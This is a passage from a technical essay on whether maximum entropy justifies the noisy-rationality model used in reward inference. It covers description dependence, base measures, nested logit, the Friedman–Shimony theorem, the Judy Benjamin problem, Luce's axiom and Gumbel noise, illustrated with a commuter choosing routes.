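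Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others, and they prove that this makes the fitted scores robust to near-copies. In a small test on answers to a single prompt, with language models writing the answers and acting as annotators, adding copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, points out that generated text is full of near-copies that differ in wording, order or length, and proposes robustness to them as a first benchmark for reward learning. Any such correction needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Procaccia and colleagues suggest the distance between the answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. A developer who uses this measure relies on the embeddings to reflect which differences matter to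 people.

### Can any rule avoid this?

Halpern and Koller asked whether another rule could do better than maximum entropy. They call a rule robust if its conclusions still hold after adding any statement that links the old description to a new one without implying anything new in the old terms. One such statement is the definition of "colourful" as "red, blue or green". They proved that every robust rule can conclude almost nothing beyond what follows logically from the constraints.

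A short argument, adapted from theirs, shows why. Suppose that a rule, given no information, assigns probability α to an object's being colourful. We could have asked whether the object is red while equally uninformed, so the rule must also assign α to red, and likewise to blue and green. If a colourful object must be exactly one of these colours, the probability that the object is colourful is both α and 3α, so α must be zero. The same reasoning would make the probability of "colourless" zero as well.

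If all we know is that the commuter with three routes averages 16 minutes, we can deduce only that the share of the 20-minute route is between zero and 60%. An observer who wants a single number has to rely in some way on how the options are described, so it is unfair to blame maximum entropy in particular for depending on the description.

Halpern and Koller also studied a weaker requirement, that our conclusions stay the same when we translate a problem from one description into another. Even this rules out assuming by default that two things are independent if we know of no connection between them. That default was the best argument for Shannon's entropy in the example of the commuter's route and her morning coffee. A defender of maximum entropy can't keep the default and also claim that the description makes no difference.

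Manfred Jaeger's *Measure Selection* examines a way to convert a rule into one that doesn't depend on the description. Converting maximum entropy this way also means that learning something we had already concluded can change our other conclusions, which doesn't happen under the original rule.

One reply, which Jaeger attributes to the mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská, is that a good rule ought to depend on the description because the choice of description is itself relevant information. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy with this view and say that a description encodes its designer's biases about the world. But they also imagine two agents with different sensors that have not yet observed anything, and say it would be strange for the agents to disagree about the distance to a tree, or to change their beliefs after swapping sensors.

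Jaeger's own example makes the reply harder to accept. Suppose we know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. Maximum entropy then gives it a probability of 0.5. If we describe life as "plant life or animal life", the probability rises to 0.75, even though we don't seem to have learned anything about Mars.

In reward inference, the reply works best when the person choosing would describe the options as the researcher does. A menu that lists four dishes may be good evidence that diners see four options. But the Pittsburgh map wasn't divided into stretches of road to record how taxi drivers think about routes. In any case, the reply gives up part of the original defence, because if the list of options carries information about the driver, a researcher who uses it has assumed more than the average features of her trips.

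### Choosing a base measure

A second reply keeps the dependence but makes it explicit. Instead of maximising entropy, the researcher minimises relative entropy from a base measure q, the distribution that counts as "no information". The solution is

P(option) = q(option) × exp(reward) ÷ Z

Ordinary maximum entropy is the special case in which q is uniform over the listed options. For the map with two bridges, we can instead have q assign one third to each travel time and split the 20-minute third equally between the bridges. The weight then returns to −0.061 per minute.

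Grünwald proves that maximum entropy always gives the same answers under two descriptions if their base measures match. He explains this with his betting game, where the base measure sets the odds. If a bookmaker replaces the ticket for the 20-minute route with a separate ticket for each bridge, and each new ticket pays twice as much, a gambler who splits his stake between them is in the same position as before. Halpern and Koller prove a similar result but conclude that maximum entropy inherits its dependence on descriptions from the uniform distribution. Switching to relative entropy lets a researcher correct the starting point but doesn't determine what it should be.

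Chatbot training uses a base measure in this form. As Pitis notes, developers usually reward a chatbot for high scores and penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before this stage of training. The solution is the formula above with the reference policy as q. If the reference policy gives ten paraphrases 5% each and a distinct answer 50%, equal scores leave those probabilities unchanged, so the paraphrases together are no more likely than the distinct answer. But a reference policy's probabilities come from earlier training, so they may just as easily favour an idea that appears in many wordings. The formula also describes the chatbot that developers are training, which is no reason to think that the annotators whose preferences they want to infer start from the same distribution.

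Grünwald suggests that researchers with no natural base measure spread q evenly over the possible values of the features instead of over the options. For the commuter, travel times of 10, 20 and 40 minutes then get one third each, however many bridges the map shows. Predictions about travel time stay the same under every description that still lets us state the constraint. Predictions about which bridge she will cross still depend on the description, and Grünwald advises against using maximum entropy at all for predictions of this kind.

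This is similar to the first step of LESS, where routes with identical features count once, but it means that a small difference in travel time can change the weight sharply. If one bridge takes 21 minutes instead of 20, there are four distinct travel times instead of three, and the weight jumps from −0.061 to −0.080 even with the same average of 16 minutes. LESS avoids the jump by treating similarity as a matter of degree, but the researcher then has to decide how quickly similarity should decrease as routes become more different.

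Grünwald also ranks uses of the principle by how much they depend on the base measure. The safest are predictions that are correct under every base measure, such as the commuter's average fuel bill. The least safe, which he calls ill-defined, give answers that vary among base measures we have no reason to choose between. The two maps give different values of θ for the same trips, so by that standard, reading θ as the commuter's dislike of delay is ill-defined unless the researcher can defend his base measure.

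### Grouping similar options

Economists often deal with duplicates by changing the model of choice. In a nested logit model, the researcher sorts the options into groups, called nests, and applies the exponential formula twice, first to choose a nest and then to choose an option within it. Pitis gives the formulas:

P(option within nest k) ∝ exp(βₖ × reward)

P(nest k) ∝ exp(μ × Vₖ), where Vₖ = (1 ÷ βₖ) × log Σ exp(βₖ × reward)

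The sum covers the options in the nest, so having n equally good options multiplies the nest's weight by n raised to the power μ ÷ βₖ. If μ equals βₖ, each option counts in full and the model reduces to noisy rationality. As μ ÷ βₖ approaches zero, the whole nest counts as a single option. If the two buses are in one nest and the car is in another, the commuter still drives on about half the mornings when the ratio is low.

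The nested model is more flexible than a rule that merges identical options because it allows any ratio in between, but the researcher still has to choose the nests. A bus on the motorway could belong with other buses or with other motorway trips, and a commuter who hates traffic jams may group her options differently from one who likes to read on the bus. Pitis describes training chatbots with nested preferences as an open research direction.

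### What evidence could settle the base measure?

The base measure and the reward enter the formula together:

log P(option) = log q(option) + reward − log Z

Doubling an option's base measure q and subtracting ln 2 from its reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suppose the separate route is chosen 50% of the time and the other two 25% each. With a uniform base measure, we infer that the separate route's reward is ln 2 higher than the others', but with a base measure of 50%, 25% and 25%, we infer that all three rewards are equal. Both fit the data perfectly, so more observations of the same three routes cannot distinguish them.

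Changing the set of options does help, which is why the experiment by Bobu and colleagues was informative. In the control version, the odds of going left rather than right were .475 to .525, or about 0.90. After they added two routes on the right, the odds fell to about 0.69. If we assume that the two groups of participants had the same tastes, the three right-hand routes together had about 1.3 times the weight of one. Noisy rationality predicts a figure of 3, and LESS predicts 1. In a nested model, 1.3 corresponds to a ratio μ ÷ βₖ of about 0.24. This is only a rough estimate because there were so few participants, and there is no reason to expect the same number for taxi drivers or written answers. A researcher can get a better estimate by running a larger experiment with the options that matter to him.

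Changing a feature by a known amount can avoid the problem altogether. Suppose the toll on the motorway rises from $4 to $8, and the commuter's use of it falls from 73% of mornings to 50%. Her log-odds of taking the motorway fall from 1 to 0, so each dollar costs her 0.25 units of reward. The researcher gets this figure whether his map shows one back road or several identical ones, because the base measure is the same before and after the change and cancels out. (If the new toll also made her discover routes she had never considered, it would not cancel.)

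The method works only for features that change. If a driver takes the coast road more often than we would predict from its length and tolls, she may love the view, which belongs in the reward, or the road may be the first one that comes to mind, which belongs in the base measure. We can't tell from the toll which explanation is right.

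## Is maximum entropy consistent with Bayesian conditioning?

A researcher who has fitted a model to a commuter's trips may later learn something new about her. He can update the model by Bayesian conditioning, which removes the possibilities that the new fact rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If he follows the maximum entropy principle, he can instead add the fact to his constraints and maximise entropy again. The two procedures often agree, but when they don't, he has to choose between them.

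### Where they agree

Conditioning is a special case of minimising relative entropy. When the researcher learns that an event E has happened, his new distribution must give E a probability of 1. Of all the distributions that do, the one that minimises relative entropy to the old one keeps the old odds between the possibilities inside E, as conditioning does.

Caticha and Giffin extend relative entropy minimisation to inference from data. They start from a joint distribution over hypotheses and observations, and require the observation to equal the recorded value. Minimising relative entropy doesn't change the probability of a hypothesis given an observation, so the result is ordinary Bayesian updating. If the researcher isn't sure what he saw, perhaps because he glimpsed the car at dusk, he can fix the probabilities of the possible observations instead. The same calculation gives Jeffrey's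 rule, a version of conditioning for uncertain evidence.

Maximum entropy and Bayesian conditioning can conflict when the researcher already has constraints. Seidenfeld's *Entropy and Uncertainty* gives a condition under which they agree (Result 1). The new evidence must be an event, and the old constraints must still hold after conditioning on it.

For example, suppose we know that a die's expected value is 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one sixth. A witness then reports that the last roll was a 1 or a 6. Conditioning gives each a probability of one half. The expected value is still 3.5, and maximising entropy under both constraints gives the same probabilities.

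Conditioning doesn't change the odds between the remaining options, so an exponential distribution stays exponential, with the same multiplier. If it still has the required average, it must be the maximum entropy distribution, because only one distribution of that form has that average.

### An odd roll

Now suppose the witness reports only that the roll was odd. Conditioning gives one third each to 1, 3 and 5, which lowers the expected value to 3. If we instead keep the expected value at 3.5, maximising entropy gives probabilities of .216, .318 and .466. A five is then more than twice as likely as a one, although the witness gave no reason to favour high numbers.

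The same thing can happen to an inferred reward. The commuter with three routes averages 16 minutes, which gives her a weight of −0.061 per minute. The researcher then learns that she did not take the 20-minute route this morning. Conditioning gives the 10-minute route a probability of .86 and the 40-minute route .14. If he instead maximizes entropy with the average still fixed at 16 minutes, he gets .80 and .20. Her weight changes to −0.046, so a fact about one morning would make her seem to mind delay about a quarter less.

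Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, attribute this kind of result to keeping a constraint that the new information has made obsolete. If the old constraint no longer applies, we should update in sequence, starting from the current distribution and imposing only the new constraint. If the old constraint is still valid, we should impose both at once. The average of 3.5 described many throws and the witness described a single throw, so on Giffin and Caticha's account we should update in sequence, which gives each odd face a probability of one third.

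Their combined rule for data and constraints is

P_new(hypothesis) ∝ P_old(hypothesis) × P(data given hypothesis) × exp(λ × f(hypothesis))

where f is the constrained quantity and λ is its multiplier. Without a constraint, λ is zero and this is Bayes' rule. In a sequential update, the researcher sets λ before seeing the data, so that the constraint holds for his prior. In a simultaneous update, he sets it afterwards, so that the constraint holds for his final beliefs.

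Giffin and Caticha illustrate the difference with a factory that makes loaded dice. Someone who buys one die and throws it should let the throws override what he knows about the factory's average. But an engineer who tests dice from the whole factory should keep the average as a constraint, because his data and the average describe the same population.

Suppose a survey finds that half the drivers in a city are hurried and half are thrifty. A researcher then watches one commuter take the motorway on nine mornings out of ten. If he updates in sequence, first on the survey and then on her choices, the odds that she is hurried rise to 2,981 to 1, as in the earlier calculation. If he keeps the survey result as a constraint on his final beliefs about her, the probability that she is hurried stays at one half whatever she does.

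This is a good answer to the odd roll. But the researcher must know what each constraint describes to decide whether it still applies, and maximising entropy doesn't help him decide. The answer also doesn't address what happens when he first learns a constraint.

### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

The philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised that problem in 1971. Suppose a subject can choose among three options with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and an observer knows nothing about how she chooses. Maximum entropy gives each option a probability of one third. When the observer then learns her expected reward, maximum entropy gives a noisy rationality model.

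| Expected reward learned | β | P(reward 0) | P(reward 1) | P(reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | −1 | .665 | .245 | .090 |
| 1.00 | 0 | .333 | .333 | .333 |
| 1.32 | 0.5 | .186 | .307 | .507 |
| 1.58 | 1 | .090 | .245 | .665 |
| 1.85 | 2 | .016 | .117 | .867 |

The middle option never rises above one third. Its probability is

exp(β) ÷ (1 + exp(β) + exp(2β)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 cosh β)

where cosh β is the average of exp(β) and exp(−β). This average is 1 when β is zero and larger for every other β.

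By probability theory, the observer's present probability for an option must equal the average of the probabilities he might have after learning the constraint, weighted by how likely he thinks each possible constraint is. His present probability for the middle option is one third. Every β except zero would lower it, so the average can equal one third only if he is already certain that β is zero. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and expects to learn the constraint must therefore be certain that she chooses at random, and conditioning could never change his mind about that.

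If he isn't certain, he is making a predictable mistake. Suppose he thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or −1. He would pay 33 cents now for a ticket that pays $1 if she chooses the middle option, although he knows he will value it at 24 cents after the news. To be consistent, he should start with probabilities of .378, .245 and .378, the averages of the two rows he expects.

The proof is easy when the middle option's reward equals the average of all three. The commuter's routes take 10, 20 and 40 minutes, so the 20-minute route is not the average, and its probability can rise slightly, to .346, at a weight of about −0.023. But *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) proves the theorem for any set of three or more options with different values. For a given β, the graph of exp(β × reward) ÷ Z against reward bends upwards, unless β is zero, when it is flat.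 If β might not be zero, the average of these curves also bends upwards, so it can have the same height at no more than two rewards. Starting with equal probabilities requires the same height at three or more, which is possible only if β is certain to be zero.

With only two options, there is no conflict. An observer can give the motorway a probability of one half while thinking that β is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The theorem therefore affects a choice among three chatbot answers but not a single comparison between two.

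A Bayesian can start with equal probabilities for three options without being certain of anything about β. Suppose he treats every possible set of three probabilities as equally likely and then learns the expected reward. The table gives his probability for the middle option.

| Expected reward learned | Maximum entropy | Bayesian with this prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .333 | .500 |
| 1.25 | .318 | .375 |
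| 1.50 | .268 | .250 |
| 1.75 | .174 | .125 |

If the expected reward is 1, the two outer options must be equally likely, and each can have any probability from zero to one half. The Bayesian's average for each is one quarter, which leaves one half for the middle option. Learning a different expected reward would give the middle option a lower probability, and the average over all the values he might learn is one third. Another prior would give different numbers, so the Bayesian also makes an assumption, but it doesn't prevent him from learning.

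### Replies to the theorem

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no inconsistency. They compared an observer who knows that the expected value is exactly in the middle with one who has no reason to prefer any option. Both end up with the same distribution, and Tribus and Motroni thought this was because the two descriptions of the observers' knowledge mean the same thing.

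Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that this begs the question, because the statements are equivalent only if we already accept the maximum entropy principle. Someone who has watched a driver for a year and found that her average is exactly in the middle knows something about her that someone who has never seen her does not. Friedman added that the problem was that the probability of the middle option could only fall, not that two statements led to the same distribution. To a Bayesian, a probability that can only fall was too high to begin with.

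Two other defenders, Gage and Hestenes, argued that the original distribution already implies an expected value. Friedman agreed, but pointed out that an observer can have a best estimate without being certain that later evidence will confirm it. He also considered learning only that the expected value lies in a range. Maximum entropy then picks the value in the range closest to the one uniform choice would give, as it does with tolerances on feature averages, so the middle option's probability still cannot rise.

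Another defender, Art Hobson, accepted the certainty and argued that it was reasonable. He said that if the data don't link one trial to another, an observer should be sure that the long-run average will equal the expected value, though the observer may be wrong if the data left something out. Shimony replied with the example of an ordinary die. If we know only that it is a cube with one to six spots on its faces, on Hobson's view we should be certain that its long-run average will be 3.5. But a die with its centre of mass nearer one face favours the opposite face, so we would have to give zero probability to nearly every position of the centre of mass except the exact centre. That is a strange conclusion to draw when we don't know how the die is weighted, especially since the maximum entropy principle is supposed to acknowledge ignorance.

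Shimony's answer applies well to people. A commuter's choices on different mornings are related because they reflect the same preferences, just as a loaded die's throws are related because they share the same weighting. An observer who treats her choices as unrelated has assumed that she has no stable preferences to infer.

Caticha thinks the paradox comes from misunderstanding ignorance. An observer who doesn't know which quantities matter has no constraint to impose and should use equal probabilities. If the observer knows that expected reward matters but doesn't know its value, he still has information and should use the exponential formula with β left free.

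This removes the contradiction, but it gives up the starting point that caused it. For the three options, the second observer has to average over β, so he gives the middle option a probability of less than one third before he has seen any choices. He also needs a prior for β and, as before, a reason to think expected reward is the relevant quantity.

### Averages from a sample

Jaynes took the die's average of 4.5 from a record of throws. In his Result 3, which builds on the work of Friedman and Shimony, Seidenfeld shows that a Bayesian cannot reproduce the maximum entropy answer by conditioning on that record's average if their model treats the throws as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the throws doesn't affect their probability.

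For example, suppose the researcher hears only that the commuter's trips on ten mornings averaged 10 minutes. She must have taken the 10-minute route every time, and maximum entropy makes him certain that she will take it again. He therefore gives zero probability to ten fast trips followed by a 20-minute one.

Now suppose the average was 11 minutes, so she made nine fast trips and one 20-minute trip. Maximum entropy gives a fast trip on the eleventh morning a probability of about .90. If that trip is fast, the record contains the same eleven trips as before in a different order. If order makes no difference, this sequence must also have zero probability. Since the eleventh trip is likely to be fast, that is possible only if the first ten trips had zero probability, so the researcher would have to be certain in advance that he would never see nine fast trips and one 20-minute trip.

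### Judy Benjamin

A constraint can also specify the odds between options. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, tested relative entropy minimisation on such a constraint, using a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during a war game. Half the territory belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army, and each half is divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of one quarter. Before her radio fails, an officer tells her that he doesn't know which army's territory she is in, but that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in its Headquarters area is 3/4.

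Minimising relative entropy raises her probability of being in Blue territory from one half to about .53, with about .35 for the Red Headquarters area and .12 for the Red Second Company area. Most people think the message gives her no reason to change her probability for Blue territory. If the officer had said 7/8, it would have risen to .58. Van Fraassen joked that she seems to be engaged in wishful thinking, since she becomes more confident of being among friends as the danger in Red territory grows.

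The arithmetic explains the increase. The relative entropy of her new beliefs from her old ones has two parts:

distance of the Red–Blue split from 50:50 + P(Red) × 0.131

The figure 0.131 is the relative entropy of a 3:1 split from an even one. Since it is multiplied by P(Red), moving some probability from Red to Blue reduces the total. The total is smallest when the odds of Red to Blue are exp(−0.131), or about 0.88 to 1, so the probability of Blue is 0.53.

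The same thing would happen to a researcher who thinks a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the train and, if she drives, equally likely to take the motorway or the back road. Suppose he learns that when she drives, she takes the motorway three times as often as the back road. Minimising relative entropy raises his probability that she takes the train from .5 to .53, although he has learned nothing about how often she drives.

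Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, noticed a problem like the one Friedman and Shimony had found. Any odds other than 1:1 would raise Judy's probability for Blue. If she knew that such a message was coming, she should therefore raise it before hearing the message. (Seidenfeld, too, extended the Friedman–Shimony objection to evidence about odds.)

Grove and Halpern think the error is to treat the message as an instruction to make Judy's beliefs satisfy a constraint. The officer was reporting what headquarters believed, and Judy can condition on that report if her initial set of possibilities covers what headquarters might believe as well as where she might be. They assume that every set of probabilities headquarters might hold for the four areas is equally likely, that headquarters would always truthfully report the odds within Red territory, and that Judy trusts its judgment.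 What headquarters thinks about Red versus Blue is then independent of what it thinks about the two Red areas, so the message leaves her probability for Blue at exactly one half, whatever odds she hears.

Van Fraassen credits Peter Williams with a good argument on the other side. Suppose the officer's figure had been 1 instead of 3/4. That seems to mean she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on this removes one of four equally likely areas and raises her probability for Blue to 2/3. If that probability should change smoothly with the officer's figure, then a figure slightly below 1 should also raise it, as happens with relative entropy.

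Grove and Halpern deny that the two messages are equivalent. In their model, the officer rounds his figure, so "1" means that headquarters is nearly certain which Red area she would be in if she were in Red. The probability of Blue then stays at one half. This result depends on several assumptions about the officer, and they admit that other reasonable assumptions could give other answers. They conclude that we need to think about where information came from, and that no mechanical rule is likely to replace that thinking.

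Philosophers still disagree about the case. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach supports maximum entropy. McCutcheon's *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019) says that Anubav Vasudevan sees the entropy answer as a form of charity towards the officer, because Judy assumes that his report leaves out nothing relevant. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) instead applies Jeffrey's rule and supports the result with a different measure of distance between distributions.

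One alternative measure reverses the roles of the old and new distributions in relative entropy. It leaves Blue at exactly one half, but anyone who adopts it for all constraints loses noisy rationality. With a uniform starting point and a required average, it gives

P(option) ∝ 1 ÷ (a + b × feature)

for some constants a and b, which is not exponential. The commuter's three routes get .63, .25 and .12 instead of .59, .32 and .09. So the choice of distance measure affects the formula that derivation A was supposed to justify.

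Conditioning can also go wrong if we ignore how we learned something. Suppose a friend of the commuter always names one of the two slower routes that she didn't take, choosing at random if she took neither. He names the 20-minute route. Conditioning only on the fact that she didn't take that route gives the 10-minute route a probability of .86. The right answer is .76, because he was certain to name the 20-minute route if she took the 40-minute one, but had only an even chance of naming it if she took the 10-minute one. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) discusses when conditioning on the bare fact gives the same answer as also conditioning on how we learned it. It finds that minimising relative entropy without modelling the source gives the same answer as conditioning on both in "essentially only trivial cases".

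### Is conditioning the problem?

The philosopher Jon Williamson accepts that the two rules clash, but counts this against conditioning. He thinks our beliefs should fit all the evidence we have now, so when new evidence arrives, we should apply maximum entropy again to all the evidence, old and new. Conditioning instead makes us keep conditional probabilities that we chose when we knew less.

An example shows the appeal of his view. A researcher who has given the matter little thought assigns a probability of .5 to the commuter taking the motorway tomorrow, even conditional on her taking it on 80% of mornings. He then learns that she does take it that often. Conditioning leaves his probability at .5, but the sensible answer is .8, which maximum entropy gives if he treats the 80% as a constraint.

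A Bayesian can reply that the mistake was the original conditional probability, and that no careful researcher would have chosen it. This is fair, but people do not think through every possible piece of evidence in advance. Williamson's approach lets them correct a bad prior when they notice it. Williamson also gives little weight to betting arguments for conditioning, such as the one about the 33-cent ticket.

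Under his approach, however, the observer in the example with three rewards keeps his probability for the middle option at one third today, even though he knows that he will probably lower it later and will never raise it. This would be a problem for a program that has to decide whether to ask a person another question. The program estimates the value of the answer by averaging over the beliefs it might have afterwards, and those averages wouldn't match its present beliefs.

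Another defence is that Friedman and Shimony misapplied probability theory, because a constraint is not an event. An event is something that happens, such as a trip on the motorway, and the observer can give it a probability in advance. A constraint restricts which distributions the observer may hold. Caticha defines information by this effect and writes, "The constraints are the information." Foley and Scharfenaker make a similar distinction, in which observations enter through the likelihood and expected values restrict the prior.

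If "her expected reward is 1.58" has no probability, the observer can't average over it, and the theorem doesn't apply. But he can usually give probabilities to the events through which he might learn a constraint, such as a phone call, a report or a radio message. Once he does, his present beliefs should again match the average of the beliefs he expects to hold later. This defence is even weaker in reward inference, because the averages come from recorded trips, which are events that a Bayesian can condition on directly.

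### What this means for reward inference

The calculation with the hurried and thrifty hypotheses used only conditioning, with noisy rationality as the likelihood, and none of the conflicts above arises for it. The researcher's forecast for the next morning is an average over the hypotheses, so it always equals the average of his possible later forecasts.

But Derivation A cannot justify the way this method uses the exponential formula. The derivation requires a multiplier that reproduces the average features of observed trips. The Bayesian researcher needs the formula before he has seen any trips, to predict what the commuter would do under every reward she might have. Nobody has observed the averages that each of those hypothetical rewards would produce.

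Derivation B starts from a given reward, which is closer to what he needs, but it also requires her average shortfall. Suppose he assumes nothing about how rewards affect choices. For each hypothesis, maximum entropy then gives every route the same probability. All the likelihoods are equal, so he could watch her for years without learning what she wants. *To infer anything, he has to assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, and noisy rationality is a precise version of that assumption.*

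The exponential likelihood also limits what he can learn. For a given number of trips, it depends only on their average features, as feature matching does. He could therefore misjudge a commuter who avoids the 20-minute route because of something he hasn't measured. Whether the likelihood describes people well is a factual question that an appeal to ignorance can't settle.

In practice, methods of reward inference use constraints and conditioning in different ways:

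| Method | How behaviour enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching, with path or causal entropy | As a constraint on average features | One list of weights |
| Feature matching with tolerances | As a looser constraint on average features | One list of weights, closer to zero |
| Caticha's estimate of the multiplier | By conditioning, after a constraint has supplied the exponential formula | A distribution over weights, or its peak |
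| Bayesian reward inference | By conditioning | A distribution over rewards |
| Standard chatbot reward models | By maximum likelihood | One score for each answer |

With a flat prior over the weights, the maximum likelihood estimate is the peak of the posterior that conditioning produces. With fixed features, maximum likelihood also gives the same weights as feature matching, so a researcher can't tell from the weights alone whether he is relying on conditioning or on maximum entropy.

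The difference affects how confident he should be. If the commuter averages 16 minutes, feature matching gives a weight of −0.061 whether the average is over ten mornings or a thousand. A Bayesian with a flat prior has the same best estimate, but his posterior standard deviation falls from about 0.035 after ten mornings to 0.0035 after a thousand. After ten mornings he should take seriously the possibility that she barely minds delay, but after a thousand he can rule it out if the exponential likelihood is right.

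## Can noisy rationality be justified without maximum entropy?

A Bayesian researcher needs to know how likely the commuter is to make each choice under every reward she might have. Psychologists and economists have derived the exponential formula from assumptions about how people choose, rather than adopting it as a default for when information is missing. If one of those assumptions is true, the formula gives the researcher the likelihood that maximum entropy couldn't provide.

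### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed IIA as a law of choice, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates his main result. If someone's choices from every menu obey the axiom, we can give each option a positive number v such that

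P(option) = v(option) ÷ sum of v over the menu

The axiom alone does not imply noisy rationality, because it lets v depend on reward in any way. Suppose a commuter chooses among routes of 10, 20 and 40 minutes with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which are inversely proportional to the routes' lengths. She obeys the axiom, since closing one route leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. But if each extra minute reduces her reward by the same amount, no value of β fits her choices. Going from 10 to 20 minutes halves the probability of choosing a route, so under noisy rationality going from 20 to 40 would have to quarter it, but it only halves it again.

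The exponential requires a second assumption, that the odds depend only on the difference in reward. Write ψ(d) for the odds of choosing an option over one that is worse by d. If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then a is better than c by d₁ + d₂. The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β.

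A researcher could avoid the second assumption by defining reward as log v. Everyone who obeys Luce's axiom is then noisily rational by definition, including the commuter above, whose reward would be minus the logarithm of her travel time. But reward inference usually adds reward up along a path and averages it over random outcomes, which gives reward a scale of its own. On that scale, the second assumption is a factual claim about people, as IIA is. The experiments with similar routes and the paraphrased answers already give reasons to doubt IIA.

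### Hidden noise

Random utility models describe a process that could produce such choices. The person adds random noise to the reward of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927, with normally distributed noise. We get noisy rationality if the noise is independent for each option and follows the Gumbel distribution, for which

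P(noise ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

Yellott credits Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley with a proof that treats the choice as a race between alarm clocks, one for each option. Each clock rings at a random moment, at an average rate of exp(reward). Gumbel noise is minus the logarithm of a random waiting time of this kind, so the option with the highest total of reward plus noise is the one whose clock rings first. The chance that a clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the noisy rationality formula with β = 1. For the commuter, the rates for the motorway and the back road are in the ratio 2.718 to 1, so she takes the motorway with probability .731.

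Noisier evaluation means a lower β. When β is 1, the noise in the evaluation of each road has a standard deviation of 1.28 units of reward, which for this commuter is about $5 in tolls.

Yellott proved that for menus of three or more options, Gumbel noise is the only independent, identically distributed noise that satisfies Luce's axiom. For pairs alone, other distributions can also satisfy it, though the known example is very contrived. Thurstone's normal noise gives a different rule. The table shows how often the commuter should prefer road A to road C if she prefers A to B, and B to C, with the same probability p.

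| Noise | p = .731 | p = .9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | .881 | .988 |
| Normal | .891 | .995 |
| Exponential | .855 | .980 |

The first two rows are so close that even a researcher who knew that p was exactly .731 would need about 4,000 choices between A and C to tell them apart. Good predictions about pairs are therefore weak evidence for Gumbel noise.

Yellott also looked for a positive reason to choose the Gumbel distribution. If someone chooses among one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and then among ten identical servings of each, the chance that she picks coffee presumably should not change. Among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. Under normal noise, if she picks one drink over another 73% of the time with one serving of each, she would pick it about 85% of the time with ten servings of each, because the highest of ten noise draws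 varies less than a single draw.

This argument gives every identical cup its own independent noise, which is hard to believe. Someone in the mood for coffee is in the mood for all ten cups. If identical cups share their noise, extra servings make no difference under any distribution, and the argument no longer favours Gumbel. Yellott accepts that without independence, choices cannot reveal how the noise is distributed. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, see no clear economic or psychological reason for noise of this type. (One possible reason is that the largest of many independent draws often approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. It would apply if people judged a route by the best of many versions of it.)

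Thurstone placed the noise in the person's head, whereas economists often attribute it to the observer's ignorance, as *Preferences for health insurance in Germany and the Netherlands* does. Both readings give the same formula but can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a navigation program makes the commuter take the motorway every morning, with β = 1. If her trips on the back road were mistakes, she gains 0.269 units of reward a morning. If she had good reasons for them that were missing from the program's data, such as buying bread, she loses 0.313 units, because her average reward, including those reasons, is log(e + 1) = 1.313 units above the back road's usual reward when she chooses freely and only 1 unit above it when she always takes the motorway.

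### Costly thinking

Another explanation for imperfect choices is that finding the best option takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, assume that the effort of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability p of what remains. They also assume that effort adds up over successive steps and that less probable events take more effort to reach. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the effort must be −(1/β) log p. This is Luce's equation in reverse, with a function that turns products into sums.

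A person starts with habits p₀ and moves to new choice probabilities p. She maximises

average reward − (1/β) × relative entropy of p from p₀

and the solution is p(option) = p₀(option) × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z. Suppose the commuter is initially equally likely to take either road, the motorway is 1 unit better, and β is 1. If she doesn't think at all, she gets 0.5 on average. If she makes sure of the motorway, she gets 1 but pays 0.693 for the effort, leaving 0.307. The best compromise is to take the motorway with probability .731, which leaves 0.620.

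Ortega and Braun point out that the same mathematics can describe an observer who maximises entropy for a given expected reward, as in derivation B, or a person who maximises expected reward with a limited capacity to process information. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the second interpretation to justify modelling people as noisily rational. It improves on derivation B in one respect, because trading off reward against information processing at a fixed rate gives a constant β, whereas a constant shortfall gave a different β for every menu.

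It also raises a puzzle, because the commuter can choose the motorway with a probability of exactly .731 only if her choice depends on the motorway being 1 unit better. If she already knows how much better it is, she has nothing left to work out about which route to take.

Matějka and McKay avoid this puzzle by assuming that she starts without knowing the rewards. She can ask any questions she likes before choosing, and she pays λ for each unit by which she expects the answers to reduce the entropy of her beliefs. This is roughly like paying the same price for each yes-or-no question. The best strategy gives

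P(option) = P₀(option) × exp(reward ÷ λ) ÷ Z

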